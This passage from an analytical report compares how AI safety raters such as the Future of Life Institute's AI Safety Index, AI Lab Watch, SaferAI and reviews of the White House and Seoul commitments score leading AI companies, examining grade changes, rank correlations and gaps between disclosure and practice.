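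Since July 2025, three somewhat different panels have given the leading company, Anthropic, nearly the same overall score, and all judged it well short of adequate. The steady score doesn't show that Anthropic's practices stayed the same, because changes in its grades for individual areas happened to cancel out. Between July 2025 and July 2026, its grade rose from C to B- for frameworks and from D to D+ for existential safety, but fell from A- to B for governance and from A- to B+ for information sharing.

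Changes to the panel could also have hidden a real trend. Only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have served on all four panels. Replacing one of five reviewers in each domain with someone who grades a full letter lower would reduce every company's score by 0.2, ten times the change in Anthropic's score over that year. The grading standard may have changed too. The Institute asks reviewers to grade on an absolute scale, but in 2024 it also told them to expect more of companies with more capable models. If reviewers still do this, a constant grade could mean that Anthropic's safety work improved about as fast as its models.

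DeepSeek's scores show that comparisons between editions can be unreliable. It scored 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 in December 2025 and 0.47 in July 2026. Its risk assessment score rose from 0 to 1.00 between the two 2025 editions, although its flagship model was still R1 and it answered neither survey. DeepSeek may have disclosed more in that time, but the Future of Life Institute had also started giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and had added two reviewers, one of whom runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

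### What the median company would gain by matching the leader

The Index gives only one grade per domain, so it can't be used to calculate a peer ceiling criterion by criterion. A rougher calculation compares the median company in each domain with the leader, counting an A (4.0) as full marks. In information sharing, the leader has a B+ (3.3) and the median company has a D (1.0), which is 3.0 points short of an A. Matching the leader would gain the median company 2.3 points, or about 77% of that shortfall.

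| Domain | Leader | Median | Gain from matching the leader | Points missing | Share of missing points gained | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | D (1.0) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 77% | 74–90% |
| Governance | B (3.0) | D- (0.7) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 70% | 67–79% |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | D (1.0) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 57% | 52–67% |
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | D- (0.7) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 48% | 43–61% |
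| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C- (1.7) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 43% | 35–57% |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | F (0) | 1.3 | 4.0 | 33% | 18–42% |

The last column is there because the Institute published only letter grades for each domain in 2026, and it rounds averages down. A D, for example, could stand for any average from 1.0 to just under 1.3. Even at the extremes of these ranges, companies could gain a much larger share of the missing points in information sharing than in existential safety.

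The exact domain scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 show a similar contrast: 89% for governance, 82% for information sharing and 18% for existential safety. Safety frameworks scored 26%, less than half the 2026 figure. One reason is that five of the seven companies had a framework then, while five of nine do now. Adding companies without frameworks lowered the median and widened the apparent adoption gap, which could happen without any company abandoning its framework.

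The choice of companies matters even more if we count only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By copying, the median company in this group would gain 57% of its missing points in governance, 46% in information sharing, 10% in existential safety and nothing in risk assessment, where three of the five share the top grade. Most of the possible gain from copying would therefore go to companies outside the top three.

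These percentages treat the steps between letter grades as equal, but the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 points and the others are worth 0.3 or 0.4. The steps also differ in difficulty. A company can get from a D to a B in information sharing mostly by publishing things it already has or could write in a few weeks. A B in existential safety requires a strategy with technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe, and it is doubtful that anyone has these yet. The leader's 33% therefore doesn't mean that it has gone a third of the way towards controlling more powerful systems.

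Existential safety looks mostly like a knowledge gap. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy, but placed them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. A competitor could match them on both by hiring researchers and giving outsiders money or access to its models. That would probably raise an F to the leaders' level of D or D+, but copying the leaders could not raise the grade further.

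The 77% for information sharing is mainly evidence of an adoption gap in disclosure. Anthropic is the only company that publishes both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. Any of the others could do the same immediately, but their models might be no safer. The governance category includes more practices that protect people directly, though some are hard to copy. For example, Anthropic's legal structure obliges it to serve a public benefit alongside profit. Google DeepMind would struggle to adopt that structure while it remains part of Google.

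### Unused safeguards and undisclosed ones

The Future of Life Institute interprets the spread of grades largely as an adoption gap. In July 2025 it argued that voluntary pledges are not enough because, without a legal minimum for all companies, a few motivated ones use stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards. Five months later, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement of the index's third edition, attributed the gap between the leaders and the rest to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety processes, and uneven adoption of robust evaluations. Only the third reason is clearly an adoption gap, since the first is a difference in documentation and the second could be either.

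The Institute's reading works best for measures that consist of publishing something. Z.ai and Mistral, for example, promised in Seoul to publish a framework and still had not done so in 2026. Keeping one private would not fulfill that promise.

Uplift trials are a better test because they are real experiments, in which researchers compare how well people carry out steps towards, say, making a biological weapon with and without a model's help. In 2024 Meta gave teams of two people six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack, and experts compared the plans of teams with and without access to its model. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to have run such a trial on its flagship model. In the next two editions of the index, the Institute found no company that had done so for the models it examined.

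Leading companies have used this known measure and then left it out, at least for these models. They may have had reasons, since the trials are slow and companies now release models every few months. But the omission shows a weakness in comparing companies with the leader. When the leader drops a measure, the shortfall that others could close by copying the leader gets smaller, even though the measure is as well known as before.

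For most other indicators, it is still hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The Institute also can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Leaving out the information sharing domain would only swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the ranking of nine companies. But transparency could still affect the ranking through the other domains, because the reviewers depend on published documents there too.

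### Whistleblowing policies and records

Whistleblowing is the only subject on which the Index systematically compares a company's documents with its conduct. The Institute's staff scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, mostly taken from international standards such as the European Union's whistleblowing directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company averaged above 1.0.

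The staff gave 0 for any item on which they had no information, so the other companies' low scores don't show that they have no policy. Mistral, which averages 0.5, says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy. Google has not published its policy either, but it scored almost as high as Anthropic because it described the policy in the survey. The gap between Google and Mistral may therefore be largely due to documentation.

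The companies with high scores could each improve by copying the others. Anthropic gets 10 for a system that lets investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, while OpenAI, Google and Meta get 0. But it gets 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, for which OpenAI and Google get 10. Anthropic and OpenAI each average a little over 8 on the eight items about reporting channels, and a company that copied the best answer to each item would average 10. Even the leaders score at or near 0 on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. The international standards cover both subjects, so the companies wouldn't need to invent a method.

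Reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated people who spoke out in ways that were inconsistent with their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, an alleged firing at OpenAI and retaliation at Alibaba against a person who had reported a sexual assault. These cases probably partly explain why four companies whose policies score within a point of each other received governance grades ranging from Anthropic's B to Meta's D+.

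A company can therefore adopt a known measure on paper but not in practice, like the imaginary company Cedar. For these four companies, ratings based on documents alone would make the adoption gap look smaller than it is. But a company's public record is imperfect evidence too. Large companies have more employees who might complain and more journalists watching them, and a company that silences people effectively may have no reported cases at all. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had neither a public policy nor a known incident. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported.

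Whistleblowing policies seem to be spreading. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published one, after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff, and the Institute urged the others to follow. Anthropic described its policy in the next survey and had published it by early 2026. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, cited Google's openness about its own policy as an example of progress. The ratings may have helped, but these companies also had a legal reason to act, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers.

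### Replies from the rated companies

Google DeepMind has made the most direct objection. After the July 2025 edition, a spokesperson said that the Index did not account for all the company's safety efforts and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured", according to News Sniffer's copy of the news article *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*. This is almost certainly true, because no outsider sees everything a company does. But the spokesperson is not reported to have named any measure that the reviewers missed, and Google DeepMind had not answered the survey, where it could have listed some.

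The Institute partly accepts the objection, acknowledging in its reports that the indicators cover only practices with enough public evidence and may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. In July 2025 it advised readers to treat the results as one input among many. Its practical response is the survey, which lets companies report unpublished work.

Google DeepMind answered the next survey, and its score rose from 1.76 to 2.08. The company may have received credit for work it was already doing, but it had also expanded its framework to cover more risks, which reviewers praised. The Institute had meanwhile moved lobbying, for which reviewers had marked the company down, from governance to information sharing. This may be why the company's governance grade rose from D to C- while its information-sharing grade fell from B to C. The rise in its overall score therefore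 can't be used to measure how much existing work the earlier edition had missed.

Mistral told Axios that the Index's method penalises open models like its own, whose weights anyone can download (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argues that businesses using such a model can add the controls they need, and that open scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

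Releasing open weights can lower a company's score. One indicator covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard once the weights are public. In July 2025 reviewers criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for releasing weights, though they also credited them with the privacy that users gain by running a model on their own computers. But openness explains little of Mistral's last place, because a company that releases weights can still publish a framework, test for dangerous capabilities and answer a survey. Meta published a framework after releasing open models, and Z.ai answered the survey.

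Other replies have been less informative. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) in a general statement that it would continue to innovate on safety, and xAI replied "Legacy media lies," apparently in an automatic response. The other six companies did not immediately comment.

Companies seem to take the survey more seriously than they once did. In 2024 OpenAI refused to take part, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. All four answered in 2026. Tegmark, who has an obvious interest in the survey's influence, told Axios that it was already affecting discussions inside companies.

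### A campaigning organisation as rater

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation that low grades would seem to justify. Tegmark told Kulp that he wants an equivalent of the FDA, the US food and drug regulator, to which AI companies would have to prove that their models are safe before selling them. In October 2025 the Institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

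The Institute's main safeguard is to leave the grading to outside reviewers, whom it selects for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest. It also searches for evidence the same way for each company and publishes the findings with the survey answers, so companies and critics can look for mistakes. There is no obvious sign that it favours its supporters. Elon Musk's company xAI has just received an F, although Musk was an early supporter of the Institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

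The panel's independence has limits, though. Tegmark invited the first reviewers, and the Institute's staff still choose the indicators, assemble the evidence and score the whistleblowing policies. A reviewer can have no financial conflict and still share the Institute's outlook. Axios notes that several reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI, and one, Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel with more sceptics of AI risk might have given every company a higher grade, so the letter grades deserve less trust than the ranking.

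Some indicators could also affect the ranking because they reward companies for agreeing with the Institute. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement. If reviewers weight all ten equally, these two are worth at most 0.13 points of the overall score, enough to swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but no other companies next to each other in the ranking. Another indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A company that sincerely thinks these risks are small, as Mistral's leaders seem to, will lose points in both information sharing and existential safety. Without those two domains, Anthropic would still rank first, OpenAI second, Google DeepMind third and Mistral last.

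## AI Lab Watch and the disagreements between ratings

The Future of Life Institute's ranking may partly reflect its panel's outlook, so it helps to see whether people with other criteria rank the companies in the same order. One such comparison is AI Lab Watch, for which Zach Stein-Perlman alone chose the criteria, set the weights and scored the companies.

### What AI Lab Watch counts

Stein-Perlman launched the site in 2024 and redid its content from scratch in 2025, as he announced in *I made a new safety scorecard*, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025. His main worry is that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad, and he chose the categories with that in mind. For each one he lists actions that companies should take and collects public information on whether they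 take them. These were the scores on 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
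| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

A model is scheming when it pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting model weights and code even from the world's most capable hackers. Companies earn credit for boosting safety research when they publish their own work, mentor outside researchers and give them deep access to models.

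Stein-Perlman weights each criterion by how important it currently is for safety and by how much the evidence on it reveals about a company. A vital practice that outsiders can't observe therefore counts for little. This is a sensible response to the documentation problem, but it makes the scores depend mostly on work that outsiders can see. Anthropic gets more than three-quarters of its points from risk assessment and safety research, the areas where companies publish the most.

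A company that matched the best score in every category would get 29%, two points more than Anthropic. The figure would be somewhat higher if the best scores were taken criterion by criterion, as SaferAI does. Copying could raise Meta, the median company, from 5% to 29%, still far below 100%. Scheming, misuse and extreme security make up 45% of the weight, and no company scores above 12% on any of them. It is hard to say how much of this shortfall reflects a lack of knowledge, because Stein-Perlman mostly asks companies to prepare for models more capable than those of 2025, and some companies may have decided to wait.

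### Objections from readers

Stein-Perlman writes on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers," and says the weights and the scores on particular criteria are largely judgment calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the rebuilt version to an online forum, he said he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information.

One reader asked why, in that case, the site displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the categories where companies differ most. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody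 in the thread answered him.

A score of 50% for risk assessment doesn't mean that a company has removed half the risk or is twice as safe as one with 25%. The four-point gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore deserves little weight. The sixteen-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta deserves more, because Google DeepMind leads Meta in every category.

Some readers of the 2024 version had raised a more specific problem. They thought its security scores were backwards, since Google has protected valuable systems for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman shared that impression, but said he couldn't measure the quality of a company's security with objective criteria and public information.

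One of the readers who criticised the security scores also complained that the criteria focused too much on rogue AI and too little on biological weapons, and that companies got credit for promises they could easily break. In the 2025 version, scheming still carries nearly twice the weight of misuse. But moving all of scheming's weight to misuse would leave the companies in the same order, because they all score so low on both.

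Readers also objected that the 2024 criteria marked companies down for releasing model weights, even if they had assessed the risks and found them acceptable. Stein-Perlman agreed that some of the wording was flawed but doubted that fixing it would change any company's score at the time, since a company would still have needed a credible plan for its later, more dangerous models.

### How closely the rankings agree

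Five companies appear in all three ratings. The next table gives their ranks among the five, with their scores in brackets. The Index scores are from July 2025. The SaferAI scores are from its later revision, which ranks the five in the same order as its July 2025 ratings.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.64) | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.10) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) |
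| Google DeepMind | 3 (1.76) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) |
| xAI | 4 (1.23) | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) |
| Meta | 5 (1.06) | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two such orders are, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. It equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. Between the Index and SaferAI, the differences are 0 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 1 for Google DeepMind and xAI, and 2 for Meta. The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. AI Lab Watch has a correlation of 0.8 with the Index and 0.7 with SaferAI.

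With only five companies, a correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 would match the Index at least this well, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. The correlation is also sensitive to small changes. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind about a point below Meta, and if it had ranked the two the other way round, the correlation would have been 0.9. Using the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, in which Meta ranks above xAI, would also give 0.9.

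Nearly all the agreement between the Index and SaferAI is about the top two companies. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and two random orderings of five companies would match in the first two places only one time in twenty. For the other three companies, the correlation is −0.5. Both ratings place Google DeepMind above xAI, but one places Meta above both companies and the other places it below both. Second place is also uncertain, because AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind second for its research and planning.

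### Evidence that the ratings share

These raters did not work entirely independently, which makes their agreement less convincing. SaferAI supplied the analysis for safety frameworks, one of the Index's six domains. According to the Institute's own announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the July 2025 edition includes SaferAI's framework grades, which SaferAI published the same day. About a sixth of the Index therefore reflects SaferAI's judgment, as interpreted by the reviewers.

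This borrowing doesn't explain the correlation, because the Index would rank the five companies in the same order without the frameworks domain. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all got a D+ in that domain, so it didn't separate them, and Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough apart in the other domains to stay in the same order.

A more serious problem is that all the raters depend heavily on what companies publish. A report of tests for dangerous capabilities earns credit for risk assessment in both the Index and AI Lab Watch. A published safety paper also earns credit in both, under the Index's indicator for technical safety research and AI Lab Watch's category for boosting such research. The raters will therefore tend to agree that a company that publishes a lot is doing well, whether or not its practices are better.

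The raters could agree with each other even if every company did the same things. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of three unrelated parts that vary equally between companies: what the company does, how much it publishes, and the rater's own error. Two raters share the first two parts, so their scores have a correlation of 2/3. If all the companies did exactly the same things and differed only in how much they published, the correlation would drop to 1/2. Five companies are too few to distinguish between those correlations. Anthropic's first place in all three ratings is good evidence that raters find more to credit in its public record, but weaker evidence that it uses more safety measures.

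### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The disagreements may be more informative than the agreement, because the choices behind them can be traced. Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies, including MSCI and S&P Global. An earlier draft, which covered five agencies, found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan.

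Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories, which let them split the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight. Scope is which subjects a rater includes, such as whether it counts lobbying at all. Measurement is how a rater judges a subject that others also include. One agency might check whether a company has a code of conduct, while another counts incidents. Weight is how much each subject contributes to the total. They attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight.

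The same split helps explain why SaferAI puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while the other two raters put it well below. (AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind at 21% in July 2025 and at 20% in the later version that SaferAI cites.)

Different weights can't be the main reason the ratings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so it would rank higher however Stein-Perlman weighted them. In the July 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind the higher grade in five domains and the same grade in safety frameworks, so no change of weights would put Meta ahead there either. SaferAI's order depends much more on its weights. Meta scores 41% for risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could lead to harm) and Google DeepMind 13%, but Google DeepMind leads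 by 43% to 18% on covering and justifying the known risks. Each subject makes up 40% of the risk identification score. If SaferAI had given risk modelling 30% and known risks 50%, Google DeepMind would have ranked above Meta.

The ratings differ in scope, which explains part of the reversal. SaferAI rates only the frameworks, so Google DeepMind gets no credit for its safety research. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 56% for boosting research and Meta 28%, which accounts for about 4 of the 16 points between them. In the Index, the largest source of Google DeepMind's lead is information sharing, where it got a B and Meta got a D. That difference accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.7 points between their overall scores. Much of that domain, such as whether a company reports serious incidents or answers the Institute's survey, falls outside SaferAI's study.

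What a rater measures matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, which all three raters consider. SaferAI looks at what companies promise in their frameworks about such tests, and by Stelling and colleagues' criteria Google DeepMind scores about 24% and Meta about 20%. Stein-Perlman looks at what the companies have reported doing, and gives Google DeepMind 29% for risk assessment and Meta 1%. This category accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two companies on AI Lab Watch. In July 2025 the Institute's reviewers similarly found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

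Meta had therefore promised such tests about as firmly as Google DeepMind, but had published much less evidence of running them. It may have tested more than it reported. But a company that hasn't run tests can promise them more easily than it can produce a detailed report of results, so AI Lab Watch and the Index are better guides to an adoption gap in testing than SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues describe the ratings as complementary because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. That describes the difference over research well. On testing, though, the raters assess the same practice and reach very different results, so readers have to decide whether to trust promises or reports more.

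If we count testing as measurement and research as scope, measurement makes up about 46% of the gap on AI Lab Watch and scope about 24%. The rest is spread over smaller categories that mix the two. These shares resemble the pattern in ESG ratings, but they come from one pair of companies and depend on how we define the categories. Someone who regards promised tests and reported tests as separate subjects would attribute the whole difference to scope.

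Meta ranks above xAI on AI Lab Watch only because of the category weights. The two companies have the same score in five of the seven categories. In the other two, Meta gets 28% for boosting research and zero for sharing risk information, and xAI gets the reverse. Stein-Perlman gives research a weight of 14% and information sharing 8%. If the two weights were equal, the companies would tie, and if they were swapped, xAI would be ahead, as it was in the July 2025 Index.

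### Reputation and the lack of a measurable outcome

Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influences how it measures that company on particular subjects. A rater who thinks well of Anthropic might read an ambiguous passage in its favour and judge the same passage more harshly in a document from xAI. SaferAI's narrow checklists and published reasoning give some protection against this. Stein-Perlman, who scored everything himself, and the Institute's reviewers, who may grade one company in several domains, are more exposed.

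The AI Lab Watch scores don't suggest a very strong effect. Anthropic comes first overall but scores below Google DeepMind on scheming, extreme security and planning. xAI scores 28% for sharing risk information and 2% or less on everything else. A milder bias could still exist, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. They would need raters to score the same documents without knowing which company wrote them, and most frameworks would be easy to recognise even with the names removed.

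Making every rater use the same method would remove much of the disagreement, but it might not make the results more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings because a standard would lock in an imperfect measure, make ratings easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better measures. An AI developer could similarly manipulate its rating under a single official checklist by writing its framework to match.

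The same researchers found that ESG scores contain useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. AI safety ratings have no comparable outcome to test them against. Berg (2025), a later summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they aren't predictions of one measurable outcome. A credit agency eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay. Safety raters try to judge how well companies would prevent disasters that may never happen, and a company with poor safeguards could go years without one.

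## Checks of kept promises and of transparency

Several groups have checked companies against a fixed list of recommendations, promises or disclosures. Raters who use a list do not have to decide what good practice is, but they still have to find out whether each company follows the list, usually from the company's own documents.

### The British government's 42 practices

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI released their safety policies on 27 October 2023, the day the British government published its 42 recommended practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh and fourteen other researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 if the policy might meet it and 0 if it did not. At least two people checked each score.

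Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. A "maybe" counts for half, so these percentages are not the share of practices a company met. Anthropic's 82% is 69 points out of 84, which it could have earned by clearly meeting anywhere from 27 to 34 practices.

Much of the difference at the top came from Anthropic's published policy on how it would scale up its models safely. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. This was a real difference in adoption, at least on paper, but the other three have since published frameworks.

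Other lost points look more like differences in documentation. Anthropic seems to have thought that the government's questions about data concerned only user data, so it didn't describe how it collects or audits training data. Amazon's response was short and didn't mention model cards. Meta lost most of its points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, which are hard to reconcile with its release of weights.

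None of the six companies met the recommendation to prepare for worst-case misuse, including by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Quick withdrawal requires little, if any, new science when a company runs the model on its own servers. All six met the recommendation to conduct safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that this recommendation was too vague.

The review ranks Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in the same order as AI Lab Watch, but the two rankings are not independent because Stein-Perlman worked on both. Microsoft was joint second in the review but scored only 3% on AI Lab Watch in 2025. It had described good policies, whereas Stein-Perlman was looking for reported actions when scoring companies for AI Lab Watch.

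### Promises to the White House

The six companies had not promised to follow the British list, but they had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Nine other companies made the same commitments that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, watermarking, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI to address problems such as climate change.

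Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if documents it published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

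The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

At least one company earned a point on each of the 30 indicators except helping citizens to understand AI. The peer ceiling is therefore 97% (29 of 30), compared with 54% in SaferAI's study of frameworks. An average company could gain about 93% of its missing points by matching the best company on each indicator, so a knowledge gap explains almost none of the shortfall. This is unsurprising, since the White House mostly asked for things companies could already do in 2023.

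The low bar also means that a point doesn't always prove a company kept its promise. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child abuse material, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents such material from being detected. Companies whose main models produce no sound or images got all four watermarking points by default. The software company Palantir got half of its 14 points by default.

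The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership earned two of the 30 points, because the researchers counted the Forum as a place where companies share information about risks. This explains at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap between the groups. The members may also keep more of their promises, or they may have more staff to write about what they do.

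### Protecting model weights

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The 23% includes full marks that Palantir received by default because it doesn't seem to develop frontier models. Without Palantir, the average is 18%, and ten of the remaining fifteen companies scored zero.

The three indicators are keeping the weights in a secure environment, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

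| Company | Score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 67% | Security controls for weights and an insider risk programme, but no statement that it limits access to the weights specifically |
| OpenAI | 67% | Secure research environments and an access system that covers weights, but nothing on insiders |
| Microsoft | 67% | Security controls for its models and limits on access, but nothing on insiders |
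| Google | 33% | Limits on access, but no account of how it secures the weights of its Gemini models |
| Amazon | 33% | Security practices for weights on its cloud, but nothing on access or insiders |
| Meta | 0% | An intention to detect insider threats, but no evidence that it does |
| IBM | 0% | Security services for clients, but no clear statement that it uses them for its own models |

IBM's zero probably doesn't reflect a lack of security. It would be odd for a company that sells such services not to protect its own models. The same is true of Salesforce, which sells insider threat detection and also got zero. Cohere limits access to its cloud infrastructure, and the start-up Inflection AI limits access to its data and code, but both got zero because neither mentions weights. Any of these companies could be applying a measure without publishing that it does, like the imaginary Birch.

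Amazon's low score also depends on which documents the raters read. It gets only 33% here, but it has the best security score in SaferAI's study because its safety framework describes its protections in detail.

Security differs from most safety measures because a detailed description of it could help a thief. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep it secret, and the most careful ones might publish the least. Suppose half of all companies have strong security, and 20% of those describe it, while 30% of companies with weak security claim to have strong security to reassure customers. A company that says nothing would then have about a 53% chance of having strong security (0.40 out of 0.75), so silence would be very slight evidence of good security.

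Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept their promises in private, since only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. They still think it fair to count only public evidence, because the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also lets each company control its score. The researchers acknowledge that full disclosure about security could weaken it. But at least one company had documented each of the three practices, so they argue that others could disclose more without losing anything.

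This is a good reason to expect more disclosure, since a company gives away little by saying that it has a programme to detect insider threats. But a score of zero still isn't evidence that the weights are unprotected.

A year later, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that eight of thirteen companies disclosed how they prevent the theft of their flagship model's weights. One was Google, which had earned no point in the earlier study for keeping weights in a secure environment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the companies and scoring rules differ. But Wan and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the White House study, say that some companies made new disclosures because of the Index. Companies that wrote their own reports for it had four to six weeks, which is too short to build a serious security programme,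 so some of them had probably already been protecting their weights. An auditor with inside access could check this without publishing details that would help a thief.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

The promise made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework avoids this problem, because a company can't keep that promise in private.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the twenty signatories have done:

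| Outcome | Original signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published an AI safety framework. METR lists them separately because IBM's summary is not a framework for managing severe risks and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices. Between 30% and 40% of the signatories had not done what they promised, depending on whether one counts IBM and Samsung as having done so.

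Outsiders can verify that some companies have not published a safety framework. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, because twelve competitors have published frameworks that the others could copy, and METR offers example drafts, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. The companies without a framework may have decided that it was not worth the effort or the legal exposure.

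The finding is well supported but limited in scope. All five frontier developers in SaferAI's ratings published a framework, so the record doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show that the other developers do nothing about safety. Inflection AI, for example, was one of only two companies to convince the White House study's researchers that it gives its trust and safety team real power. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee much about its content. According to METR, NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes.

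### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

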